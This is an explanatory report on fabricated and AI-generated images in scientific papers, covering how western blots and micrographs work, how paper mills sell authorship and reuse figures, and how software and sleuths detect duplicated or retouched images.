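# Synthetic images in fraudulent scientific papers and the tools for detecting them

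## Why images count as evidence in scientific papers

A generated image is a picture made entirely by an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and an AI-edited image is a real picture that such a model has partly changed. In a scientific paper, either one is fraudulent when the authors present it as the record of an experiment that never took place or that came out differently. Authors were already copying, relabelling and retouching pictures of their results before these models existed, and paper mills, the businesses that sell authorship on fraudulent papers, do so in bulk. Image-generating models have made the fraud easier. In *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik wrote in 2026 that such fabrication used to demand high skill and a lot of time, and that a convincing fake now takes much less skill.

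Biology and medicine are especially exposed to image fraud because they report so much through images. Jambor (2021) cites an analysis of 8 million images from more than 650,000 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical literature. Photographs, including microscope, diagnostic and radiology images, made up 22.7% of the figures. Many of these images are themselves the result. *SILA*, a paper on a system for analysing scientific images, gives the example of *Photo 51*, the X-ray diffraction image that first clearly showed the structure of DNA.

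A picture of a sample can serve as a result because a different sample would have produced a different picture. The science photographer Frankel (2025) points out that each pixel of a photograph corresponds to photons from the real world, while a generated picture may show something that never existed. A generated image depends on the pictures the model learned from and the instructions it received, so it would look the same whatever was in the test tube. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), Bik says the photos in a paper "are proof that the experiment happened".

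Readers mostly take that proof on trust. Bik notes that peer reviewers assume good faith and do not see the raw data (the original instrument files or uncropped images behind a figure).

### What the commonly faked images show

A Western blot is an image of dark bands that shows which proteins a sample contains and roughly how much of each. If a band is dark for untreated cells and faint for treated ones, the reader infers that the treatment lowered the amount of that protein.

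A light micrograph is a photograph taken through an optical microscope, usually of cells. Biologists often attach fluorescent labels to particular molecules, so that one protein glows green and another red, and readers judge from the colours where each protein is in the cell. Researchers use other micrographs to count things, such as the cells that survived a drug. An electron microscope uses electrons instead of light and resolves much smaller things, such as the membranes inside a cell or the particles of a new material. In materials science, the electron micrograph is often the main evidence that a material has the shape and size its makers report. In its guidance, *Digital image integrity*, the publisher Springer asks for a scale bar or a stated magnification on every microscopy image, and for equal magnification when two groups are shown side by side.

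To make a stained tissue section, a technician cuts tissue into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and dyes them, commonly so that cell nuclei look blue-purple against a pink background. The reader looks for signs that, for example, a tumour has invaded its surroundings or an inflammation has subsided. Because tissue varies across a slide and the published picture usually shows only one small area, the reader also has to trust that the authors chose a typical one.

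Photographs of tumours come mostly from studies on mice. At the end of the experiment, the researchers cut out the tumours and photograph them with one row for each treatment, often beside a ruler. Readers can compare the sizes with the paper's graphs, and they take the photograph as a sign that the animals existed.

A spectrum is a curve plotted from an instrument's measurements, such as how strongly a substance absorbs light at each wavelength. The positions of the peaks indicate which chemical bonds or elements are present. Chemists use spectra as evidence that they made the compound they name and that it is reasonably pure. A forger can fake a spectrum by inventing numbers and plotting them, without using an image model.

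### One blot from sample to published panel

*Blind spots on western blots* (Kroon, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of western blotting. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug lowers the amount of a protein in cells. The researcher breaks open treated and untreated cells and loads each protein mixture into its own lane, a vertical track that starts at the top of a slab of gel. Another lane receives a marker, a set of proteins of known weight used for comparison. An electric field then pulls the proteins down the gel. Lighter proteins move faster than heavier ones, so the proteins in each lane separate by size.

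Next the researcher transfers, or "blots", the sorted proteins onto a membrane and coats it with a blocking agent such as milk, which keeps antibodies from sticking everywhere. A first antibody binds to the protein of interest. A second antibody binds to the first and carries an enzyme or a fluorescent tag, which produces light. A camera or scanner records the light, and the image shows a band wherever the protein lies. The band's vertical position on the membrane indicates the protein's size, and its darkness roughly indicates the amount; Kroon and colleagues call the method only semiquantitative. Researchers usually also probe for a loading control, a protein that should be equally abundant in every lane, to show that they loaded the lanes equally.

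Producing a blot often takes several days. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *GAN-Blot* that blots are among the most frequently manipulated images in research because of this labour and their weight as evidence. They also warn against judging a blot like an ordinary photograph. A blot records a molecular signal rather than a visual scene, so authentic blots can have faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges.

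Researchers edit the camera's image before it appears in a journal. They usually start by cropping it to a narrow strip around the band of interest, so that one figure can hold many blots. This also removes information. Extra bands higher or lower on the membrane may mean that the antibody bound the wrong protein, and without the marker lane nobody can check the protein's size. Kroon and colleagues examined 551 papers from July 2021, all from leading journals in neuroscience and cell biology. More than 90% showed only cropped blots, and more than 95% showed no marker in any blot. Only 7% of the neuroscience papers and 2% of the cell biology papers supplied full-length images in a supplement. Honest authors routinely crop their blots this way, but the convention also helps forgers, because they only have to fake a small strip with a few bands.

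Contrast adjustment can erase data even when a researcher applies it evenly to the whole image. In a common image format, each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Take a blot with a background of 200, a strong band of 60 and a faint band of 185. Adding 40 to every pixel gives 240, 100 and 225, which preserves the differences between them. Adding 80 should give 280, 140 and 265, but the scale stops at 255, so the background and the faint band both become pure white and the faint band disappears. Kroon and colleagues therefore advise authors to keep the background visibly grey, so that readers can see that nobody has lightened the blot too far.

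Figures are compressed when the researcher exports them and again when the journal publishes them. The JPEG format makes files smaller by discarding fine variation between neighbouring pixels. According to Bik in Times Higher Education, published images have lost the pixel-level detail that the camera recorded, which makes it harder to show that a picture came from an AI model. Ordinary file handling can also leave marks that resemble tampering. The Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* tells editors that inconsistencies in a figure often arise simply because an author moved the image from one program to another.

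### Where processing becomes falsification

Nearly every published image has been processed in some way, so journals have had to define how much processing is acceptable. Many follow rules that Rockefeller University Press, publisher of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, drew up in 2002. Under the current version, in the press's *Editorial Policies*, images are screened for any specific feature that someone has enhanced, obscured, moved, removed or introduced. Authors must apply changes of brightness, contrast or colour balance to the entire image, and the changes must not erase or misrepresent anything in the original, including the background. The example above violates the second condition. Authors must also draw a dividing line between lanes from different gels placed side by side and disclose nonlinear adjustments, which change dark and light areas by different amounts.

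Consistency between images matters as much as consistency within one. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* accepts contrast enhancement for a figure if researchers apply it equally to all experimental conditions, state what they did and measure no intensities afterwards. It adds that researchers sometimes treat conditions unequally by accident. Brightening each panel separately until it looks good can make a weak signal match a strong one.

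The Council of Science Editors distinguishes inappropriate manipulation from fraudulent manipulation. Inappropriate manipulation breaks the rules without affecting how the data are interpreted, as when an author wipes out the background of a gel. Fraudulent manipulation changes the interpretation, as when an author deletes a band from a negative control, a lane that should be empty if the experiment worked. The Council reports that the vast majority of suspected cases turn out not to be fraudulent. The boundary is not always clear, because it takes scientific judgement to decide whether a faint extra band is dirt or a sign of a bad antibody. An author who removes the band makes that judgement for the reader.

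### Fabrication, falsification and image reuse

For biomedical research funded by the US Public Health Service, federal regulation defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the regulation in 2024, and the preamble to its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) lists the ability to detect image falsification with AI among the developments behind the revision. The Office of Research Integrity's *What is ORI's mission?* defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". It defines falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the federation of European academies,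 has nearly the same definitions but explicitly includes images among the things that can be manipulated.

Generating a blot for an experiment that nobody ran is fabrication. Erasing a band from a real blot is falsification, whether the author used a software brush or an AI model.

Image reuse means presenting the same image, or part of it, as the result of different experiments. The US definition of research misconduct does not mention it separately. The University of Miami's *Research Misconduct* policy lists the reuse of Western blots next to the creation of a data set for an experiment that was never conducted. This fits the usual case, in which the second experiment has no result of its own and the reused image is presented as one. Reuse can also be legitimate. For example, Rockefeller University Press allows two figures to share one control if the legend states and justifies it.

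A suspicious image is not yet a finding of misconduct. The regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online text of US federal rules), requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Honest error does not count as misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that investigators establish whether the problem occurred once or is part of a pattern. Where there are many allegations, it suggests asking whether most of the errors shifted the data towards the hypothesis. Such evidence comes from laboratory records and the person's other papers, and seldom from the image alone.

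### Data and illustration

Papers also contain pictures that explain something rather than record it, such as a diagram of how a virus enters a cell, a flow chart of a trial, or a graphical abstract that sums up the findings. These pictures show what the authors think, and readers check them against the text. If an AI model draws one badly, the paper has a bad illustration, but the same model can also produce a tissue section from a similar prompt, which puts a false result in the paper.

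Publishers' rules follow this division. Elsevier's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* forbids authors to use AI to create or alter images that represent primary observations, including microscopy, histology, Western blots, radiology scans and patient images. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* allows AI tools to support certain explanatory images. The exact limits vary by publisher. Iowa State University Digital Press' *Artificial Intelligence policy guideline* (2026) allows AI-made graphical abstracts if the authors disclose the tool, while Elsevier forbids using general-purpose image generators to make them.

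Some images can't be clearly classified as AI-generated or not. The computer scientist Jinjin Gu gave Times Higher Education the example of a real photograph that AI then sharpened, relit or filled in at one spot. Gu also said that "detecting AI involvement is not the same as detecting fraud", since a disclosed AI illustration may be entirely proper, while a figure edited by conventional means may be badly misleading.

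### Four measures of accuracy

A detector, in the sense relevant here, is software that scores how likely an image is to have been generated or AI-edited. Researchers test detectors, and human readers too, on sets of images whose origin they know. Imagine a set of 100 images, of which 10 are fake, and a detector that produces these results:

| | Detector calls it fake | Detector calls it authentic | Total |
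|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Authentic images | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of fake images that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of authentic images that it doesn't flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that are fake. The detector flagged 8 fake images and 9 authentic ones, so its positive predictive value is only 47%, even though its sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

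Positive predictive value depends on how common fakes are. If half of the 100 images were fake, the same detector would flag 40 fakes and 5 authentic images, and its positive predictive value would rise to 89%. If only 1 image in 100 were fake, the value would fall to about 7%. Some papers call this measure precision. Kroon and colleagues, for example, found their blots with software that identifies the pages of a paper containing a blot or gel with 94% sensitivity and 98% precision.

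Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, which is the score above which a detector counts an image as fake. Lowering it catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more authentic images. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random authentic image. The set above has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so if the fake scores higher in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every fake scores above every authentic image. Because the AUC does not depend on how common fakes are, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still be wrong about most of the images it flags.

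## How paper mills produce papers and their figures

Some paper mills only find buyers for author positions on a manuscript that somebody else wrote. Others also write the text, supply the figures, submit the paper and pay the editor. Most of what outsiders know about the trade comes from the mills' advertisements, the offers they send to scientists, and errors and images that recur in papers by unrelated authors.

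### The customers

Customers usually need a publication to get a degree or a promotion. In Science Integrity Digest's *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (2020), Bik describes doctors in China who had to publish in an international journal to qualify but had no time for research during their training. In Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021), Brian Perron, a professor of social work, and his team report on a Russian mill called International Publisher. Most of the suspect papers they found had authors at Chinese and Russian institutions with heavy publication requirements, although China's government had recently banned such rules. Many of these academics lacked the research training, money or English to meet the requirements honestly.

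*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write their papers, or writing papers for others. Only part of this activity involves paper mills.

### Text and images in bulk

A mill can get a manuscript by paying a researcher to add co-authors to a real one. International Publisher wrote to an American nuclear physicist and offered "some profit" for adding a co-author to a paper that no journal had yet accepted. The mill also appears to use ghostwriters. Perron's team found a notice on a Russian freelance site seeking a writer for one of the titles the mill was selling. A journal on educational technology later published a paper with a nearly identical title, and two of its authors came from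 the universities named in the notice.

Biomedical papers are easy to write from a template. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (2022), by Jennifer Byrne and colleagues, describes a group of strikingly similar papers that Byrne and Cyril Labbé came across in 2017. Each reported the effects of "knocking down" one human gene, or reducing its activity, in cancer cells. A writer can turn one such paper into another by changing the gene or the type of cancer. These experiments need a control, a piece of RNA that matches no human gene, but many of the papers gave the same wrong sequence for it, which should have targeted a human gene. Independent laboratories are unlikely to make the same mistake so often, unless they copied it from each other or from a supplier. According to one retraction notice, a biotechnology company had done the experiments,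 so some of these papers may be based on real laboratory work. Bik also thinks some mills may run laboratories and sell the same pictures to several customers as different experiments.

In 2018 Jana Christopher, an image integrity analyst, described 12 manuscripts from unrelated groups whose Western blots had identical backgrounds and very similar bands. According to Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, somebody had probably pasted bands from one set of blots onto the same empty background. A forger who works this way can make many different blots from a few images. For example, 20 pictures of single bands can fill a six-lane strip in 20⁶, or 64 million, ways.

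### Prices of author positions

International Publisher sold author slots on its papers. The social scientist Anna Abalkina collected its offers for *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021). A typical offer listed the topic, the number of slots, the price, the journal's rank and field, and an approximate publication date. Buyers learned the journal's name only after paying. Perron's team found contracts on the company's web server for 8,928 slots on 2,353 papers. Slots cost between €180 and €5,000. Abalkina estimated that those on offer from 2019 to 2021 were worth $6.5 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Academic fraud factories are booming, warns plagiarism sleuth*.

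*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026), a collection of 18,710 advertisements by seven mills, provides the widest price data. About two-thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, a journal database that many institutions use to decide which publications count.

| Author position | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
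| Third | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

A mill that sold six slots on one paper at the median prices would take in about $3,500. But these are asking prices, and they vary greatly by country. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports that an Indian mill priced every slot below $150, while a Russian mill generally had the highest prices. The data include no mills from China or Iran, which Richardson calls "huge players".

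Some of the papers that mills advertise are later published. In March 2024 a mill in Iraq offered author slots at $350 to $600 on a paper about solar energy storage. The mill said the paper had already passed revision at the journal *Energy Systems*, which published a paper with the advertised title that September.

An advertised title that matches a published paper is weak evidence unless the advertisement came first, because a mill can copy titles from published papers. One Russian mill, after noticing that researchers were monitoring it, added 17,763 fake contracts with titles derived from existing articles. Perron's team therefore used dated Internet Archive snapshots of the mill's website to check that each title was on sale before the paper came out.

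### Submission and complicit editors

The mill often submits the paper itself. Perron's team notes that a free email address lets the mill pose as the author and answer the journal's questions. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, report that Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, creates new email addresses for its submissions, so the country in the address often doesn't match the author's institution.

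Because an ordinary submission can be rejected, a mill that promises publication has a reason to pay someone inside the journal. Csaba Szabo, a pharmacologist in Switzerland, describes such an approach in *Operation "Publishable Garbage"* (Szabo, 2025). A Chinese mill offered $1,500 to $5,000 per paper, either for ghostwriting or for getting its manuscripts into a journal where Szabo was an editor. *Bribery of journal editors, from China to Jordan* (Wise, 2024) documents offers of $500 to $800 per paper and submissions that journals accepted just as the money arrived.

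Special issues, which are themed collections often run by guest editors, let a mill place many papers at once. In June 2020, International Publisher advertised a paper as one of a set of ten. Nine of the ten appeared in a single issue of the educational technology journal the following year, and eight of those had an author from the same medical institution. The journal's editor said each paper had gone through double-blind peer review and the journal had not known about the scheme. According to George Washington University's summary of a 2024 investigation in *Science*, mills sometimes engineer entire special issues.

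Statistics from the journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper, suggest that paper mills may need only a few insiders. Richardson and colleagues compared the number of later-retracted papers each editor had accepted with the number expected by chance, given the journal's retraction rate in those years. They did the same for papers criticised on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, often anonymously. They also looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often. In all, they flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some concentration is inevitable because the editors were picked out partly by their retractions, and the data don't reveal whether a mill paid anyone or colleagues were doing each other favours. But the journal has retracted more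 than half of the articles accepted by one group of editors who mostly sent their own papers to one another.

Mills also switch to new journals when a database such as Scopus stops indexing the ones they use. A business called ARDA listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee publication in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One of ARDA's journals, on HIV/AIDS care, published a paper about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus later dropped a third of the indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its journals, and ARDA replaced the dropped titles with new ones.

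### The tadpole papers

The best-known case of a mill exposed by its figures began on PubPeer, where an anonymous user noticed that Western blots in different papers had the same background. Bik and three other sleuths, who go by Smut Clyde, Morty and Tiger, followed this up in early 2020. Sleuths search published papers for signs of fraud or error, often as unpaid volunteers. By 21 February the four had found more than 400 papers. Chemistry World's *AI-generated images could make it almost impossible to detect fake papers* reports that the total later passed 600.

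The blots had smooth, evenly spaced bands shaped like dumbbells or tadpoles, without the usual smears and specks. The same backgrounds recurred from paper to paper. Some papers also contained oddly shaped plots from flow cytometry, a method that measures cells one at a time. Most papers followed the same title pattern and used the same style of grey bar chart.

Some of these features are stronger evidence than others. Bik wrote that a similar layout or title is not a problem in itself, and a reader of her blog later pointed out that many honest groups use the same program's default chart style. Another reader, who asked about a paper with the same kind of title but without the characteristic blots, was told there were no grounds for suspicion. The attribution to one source therefore rests mainly on the blots. Two honest laboratories would not get the same background, because its specks and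 shading come from one particular membrane and exposure.

The authors mostly worked at Chinese hospitals and medical schools. More than 100 of the first 400 papers came from Jining No. 1 People's Hospital, but they came from many departments and had few authors in common. This pattern is hard to explain by a single dishonest research group but fits a supplier with many separate customers. All the papers had passed peer review. A reviewer who sees only one manuscript can't notice that its blots resemble those in another journal, although Bik argued that the repeated backgrounds within single papers should have been a warning.

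The list eventually reached 641 papers, and journals have responded to 473 of them. The *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted dozens in June 2021. According to Retraction Watch, *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy* named Bik in a dozen retractions, and several other Elsevier journals named her in nearly 20 retractions and expressions of concern (notices warning that a paper may be unreliable). At least one notice quoted Bik's description of the tadpole-shaped bands as the grounds for retraction.

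### Mapping shared images

Richardson and colleagues applied the same idea to all the image reuse that readers had reported on PubPeer up to February 2024. They drew a network in which each point is a paper and each line joins two papers that share an image. If paper A shares a blot with paper B, and B shares a micrograph with C, all three belong to one cluster, even though A and C have no image in common. They kept only clusters of at least 30 papers, checked five random lines in each, and discarded the cluster if any of the five was not reuse between papers. This left 2,213 papers joined by 4,188 lines in 20 clusters, the largest with 622 papers.

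The researchers then used a statistical method to divide the clusters into modules, groups of especially closely connected papers. They reasoned that if a mill made papers in batches from a fixed bank of images and placed each batch through the same contacts, the papers in a module should have come out at about the same time and with the same publishers. They expected more scatter if forgers had taken images piecemeal from many places. In nearly all the modules, publication dates and publishers were far more concentrated than expected by chance.

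This supports batch production, but it does not identify the producers. The reports come from volunteers, who may find one reused image and then search the same journal and year for more. That would make modules look more concentrated than they are. Still, two papers that present the same image as different experiments can't both be accurate, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network.

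### How large the trade is

Richardson and colleagues estimated growth from a wider collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers that experts had listed, many for reasons other than their images. The number of such papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, the yearly output of suspected mill papers would grow about 100-fold over a decade, compared with 1.6-fold for all papers.

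Detection explains part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that more people now look for mill papers and that the fraud may always have been large. The growth rate is therefore better evidence about known mill papers than about all mill papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 suspected papers that the team could find in a large open database.

Researchers can use advertisements to count paper-mill papers without relying on anyone to find the finished papers suspicious. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 publication offers from over 200 social media channels and searched for the advertised papers in the conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering society. They found 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings, with more than 6,500 authors from 55 countries. At one conference, the advertised papers made up 23.51%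 of the total. Six-author papers were unusually common, which fits an advertisement from the Indian mill that promised no more than six authors per title.

By August, the number of advertised papers that had been published had risen to more than 2,000, nearly half of the 4,407 advertised titles, according to *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026). The IEEE had retracted 66. This is strong evidence that mills deliver what they advertise, but because these are engineering papers, it is weak evidence of how many blots or micrographs are fake.

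Estimates for the whole literature are much rougher. Abalkina and Kleiner cite an estimate of 400,000 mill papers, of which journals have retracted or corrected 56,000. In Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, publishers estimate that about 2% of submissions to most journals are likely fakes, while Richardson and colleagues cite publishers that suspect up to one in seven. Many of those manuscripts are never published. Journal Metrics describes a January 2026 study in *The BMJ* in which a model trained on 2,202 known mill papers flagged nearly 10% of the cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The model used only titles and abstracts, so it may also have flagged honest papers on popular topics with conventional wording.

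Cardenuto and colleagues counted 6,046 biomedical papers that journals retracted over problems with images between 2010 and May 2024. Of those retractions, 1,376 (23%) involved paper mills.

### Reused images and generated ones

Reusing a stock image costs a mill almost nothing, but each reuse links another paper to the others. If ten papers contain the same micrograph, somebody could notice the match in any of 45 pairs and then look for the other eight papers. A forger can crop, flip or stretch the image to make this harder, though software can still find matches despite many such changes. In the case of the tadpole papers, one recognisable background led sleuths to hundreds of papers from the same mill.

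Reusing images from an image bank keeps a mill's costs low, but it also links the mill's papers to each other. A generator (a model that produces or edits images) could make new images for each paper at almost no cost, leaving no duplicates to find. Investigators would then have to judge each paper's images separately, and exposing one customer would no longer expose the rest. Investigators could still link papers through templated text, shared errors in reagent sequences, odd email addresses and the mills' advertisements.

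So mills have a reason to switch, but perhaps not a pressing one if their old images still get through. Perron's team thinks that most customers want to meet a career requirement rather than attract scientific attention. Journals have retracted fewer than a third of the known suspect papers, and many of the tadpole papers went unretracted for two years or more, by which time the buyer may already have received the degree or promotion.

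There is much less evidence on whether mills have actually switched. Bik told Chemistry World in 2022 that the images in the 600 tadpole papers may have been AI-generated, but the repeated backgrounds suggest that somebody copied at least that part of each blot. In April 2026 Perron told Retraction Watch that mills are probably outsourcing production to AI, but Perron was judging the business as a whole and was mainly concerned with text. Richardson, quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, said that science is not yet prepared for generative AI.

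Papers from 2019 and 2020 each make up about 21% of the shared-image network, those from 2021 only 6%, and those from 2022 or later 2%. This drop is weak evidence that mills switched to generated images, because readers had less time to find reuse in the newer papers, and mills may also have bought more stock images or edited the old ones more heavily. Better evidence would be a batch of papers that advertisements or templated text tie to one mill, with figures that share nothing with each other and show signs of generation. A single generated image in a published paper is weaker evidence than such a batch, because an author working alone could have made it.

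## How reused and edited images are found

The tadpole papers were discovered because their blots shared a background, which separate experiments would not produce. Most methods for finding image fraud look for random details that match like this, either between two images or between two parts of one image. Others look for a part of an image that doesn't fit the rest.

### Inspection by eye

The best-known estimate of how often papers contain duplicated images comes from a survey that one person did mostly by eye. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) covered 20,621 papers published between 1995 and 2014 in 40 journals of microbiology, immunology, cancer biology and general biology. All contained the term "Western blot", and about 40% came from *PLOS ONE*. Bik checked the blots, micrographs, flow cytometry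 plots and photographs in each paper, but not bar or line graphs. When something looked wrong, Bik adjusted the colours and contrast in an ordinary image viewer. Casadevall and Fang then checked each case independently, and they counted it only if all three agreed. They agreed on 90.4% of the papers Bik had picked out.

They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and sorted each paper by its most serious problem:

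| Category | What the figure contains | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Simple duplication | The same panel twice, labelled as different experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| II. Duplication with repositioning | Panels that overlap, with one shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
| III. Duplication with alteration | Copied lanes, bands or groups of cells, or data points added or removed | 196 | 25.1% |

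The categories are a rough guide to intent. An author can easily insert the same file twice by mistake, but moving a band within a blot takes deliberate work. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* followed up 59 duplications in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. Of these, 41 led to corrections, 5 to retractions and 13 to no action. The study concluded that most of the duplications were errors in preparing figures.

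The rate was below 2% until 2002, rose to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. Image-editing software had become common by then, and authors had started to prepare their own figures instead of leaving them to photographers. Low resolution may also have hidden some duplications in the older papers. Among journals, the rate ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected figures before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Problems also clustered by author. The team checked 2,425 other papers by researchers who were first or last author on one of 559 problematic papers, and found duplications in 11.1% of them.

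The 3.8% figure is probably too low, because Bik and colleagues compared images only within each paper and could not count the duplications they missed. The figure also depends on which duplications count as inappropriate. An earlier study of 120 papers from three cancer journals reported duplications in 24.2%, but many were images repeated for the same experiment, which does not change the result. Bik's team found a rate of 6.8% in the same three journals.

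### Newer estimates

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure. The team was reviewing animal studies to find promising treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, but had to abandon the review. They had become suspicious because hundreds of compounds had reportedly worked in animals but none works in patients. They checked the papers by eye and with Imagetwin, a commercial program that searches for reused images. They judged 243 of the 608 papers (40.0%) problematic, all but four of them because of images. In 133 papers, a figure overlapped with one in a different paper, a problem the 2016 survey had not looked for.

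Other estimates fall between these two. Aquarius and colleagues cite rates of 6.1% in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 16% in *Toxicology Reports*, 19% in animal studies of depression and more than 25% in a sample from the journal *Bioengineered*. Some of these samples came from journals or fields that already had a poor reputation, and the investigators used different methods, so none of these estimates replaces the 2016 survey for biology in general, and together they do not show that the rate rose from 3.8% to 40%.

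### From a PDF to a pair of matching panels

A person can compare the panels in one paper with each other, but cannot compare them with the rest of the literature. A paper with 40 panels has 780 pairs to compare. Checking the same panels against a database of 75 million images would take 3 billion comparisons.

*Strengthening Scientific Integrity*, by Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, describes how software gets around this. The software first extracts the figures from the PDFs, splits them into panels, and discards graphs and drawings. A neural network then turns each panel into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking panels. Computers can compare these lists very quickly, so the program searches the whole database for the panels most similar to the one in question and closely examines only those.

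To examine two panels closely, the program can use keypoints, which are small distinctive spots such as a speck or the corner of a cell. It describes the area around each keypoint in numbers that change little when someone rotates, resizes or brightens the image. It then pairs keypoints in one panel with those in the other that have similar descriptions. Some pairs match by chance because many cells look alike, so the program tests whether one movement of the whole panel explains the pairs.

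Suppose that an author cuts two panels, each 400 pixels wide and 300 high, from one photograph of cells and labels them "untreated" and "treated". Panel B starts 200 pixels further right and 20 pixels lower than panel A. The program finds five pairs of keypoints, whose positions it measures from the top left corner of each panel:

| Pair | Position in A | Position in B | Movement from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
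| 1 | (250, 80) | (50, 60) | (−200, −20) |
| 2 | (310, 200) | (110, 180) | (−200, −20) |
| 3 | (360, 130) | (160, 110) | (−200, −20) |
| 4 | (220, 260) | (20, 240) | (−200, −20) |
| 5 | (90, 150) | (330, 40) | (+240, −110) |

The first four pairs all fit the same shift, so the program keeps them and discards the fifth as a chance resemblance. Two photographs of different cells would not match this way. The shift also shows that the panels overlap in an area of 200 by 280 pixels, or 47% of each panel.

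If the author had also flipped panel B, the first three pairs would have moved by +100, −20 and −120 pixels horizontally, and no single shift would fit. So the program also tries a mirrored copy of each panel. To allow for rotation, stretching and tilt, it fits a homography, a more flexible transformation with eight adjustable numbers. Each pair of points fixes two of these numbers, so a homography can fit almost any four pairs exactly, and agreement counts as evidence only from the fifth pair on. For a similar reason, an older method that Cardenuto and colleagues used for comparison discards any two images with three or fewer matching points.

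The program scores each pair of panels by the share of their area that matches, and links high-scoring pairs into groups. Cardenuto and colleagues tested it on paper-mill articles that Bik and other sleuths had reported, mixed with thousands of unrelated documents. It found all the reported articles.

A person still has to interpret each match, because two panels may properly show the same thing, such as a shared loading control. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) treats the results of another program, FigCheck, as signs of possible duplication, not proof of misconduct. Aquarius's team cleared 7 of its 250 suspicious papers after a closer look or a response from authors or editors.

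General-purpose AI models can now compare figures too, including ones with no pixels in common, such as a line chart redrawn as a bar chart from the same data. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on about 5,100 pairs of figures, half cases of reuse and half look-alikes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 96.3% correct. It caught 99.8% of the reuse, but its results imply that it also wrongly reported reuse in about 7% of the look-alikes. At that rate, the 780 pairs in the 40-panel paper would produce more than 50 false alarms, though most of those pairs would look less alike than the ones in the test. The models were worse at locating the reused part, which the best one marked correctly in both figures in 75.2% of cases.

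### What splicing and retouching leave behind

Splicing means joining pieces from different images or from different parts of one image. In a blot, it often shows as an abrupt vertical change in the background between two lanes. Bik's survey recorded such cuts but did not count them as problems, since the bands on either side may be accurate. It did count "patching", where a rectangle with a different background hides part of the image, and "stamping", where the same small area appears several times. It did not count patches over empty background, which authors may use to remove a stain.

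Some retouching involves no duplication. In *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*, the molecular biologist and sleuth Sholto David (2023) shows a tissue image in which somebody seems to have pasted enlarged cells into the middle and painted over the sharp edges. David left the paper containing the image out of a count of duplications because there was no second copy to point to.

Noise, the random variation in brightness between pixels, can reveal an edit that the eye misses. A blot's background might have an average brightness of 200, for example, with most pixels within 6 of that value. If a forger covers a band with a flat grey of exactly 200, the patch looks right, but its pixels don't vary. A patch from a longer or shorter exposure may vary too much or too little. Software can measure the variation in each small block of the image and mark the blocks that differ from the rest.

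JPEG compression can also reveal a pasted piece. It stores an image in squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. A piece pasted from another JPEG keeps its old grid, and if the forger ignores the grid when placing the piece, the two grids have only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. The piece may also have lost more or less detail than its surroundings because it was saved at a different quality.

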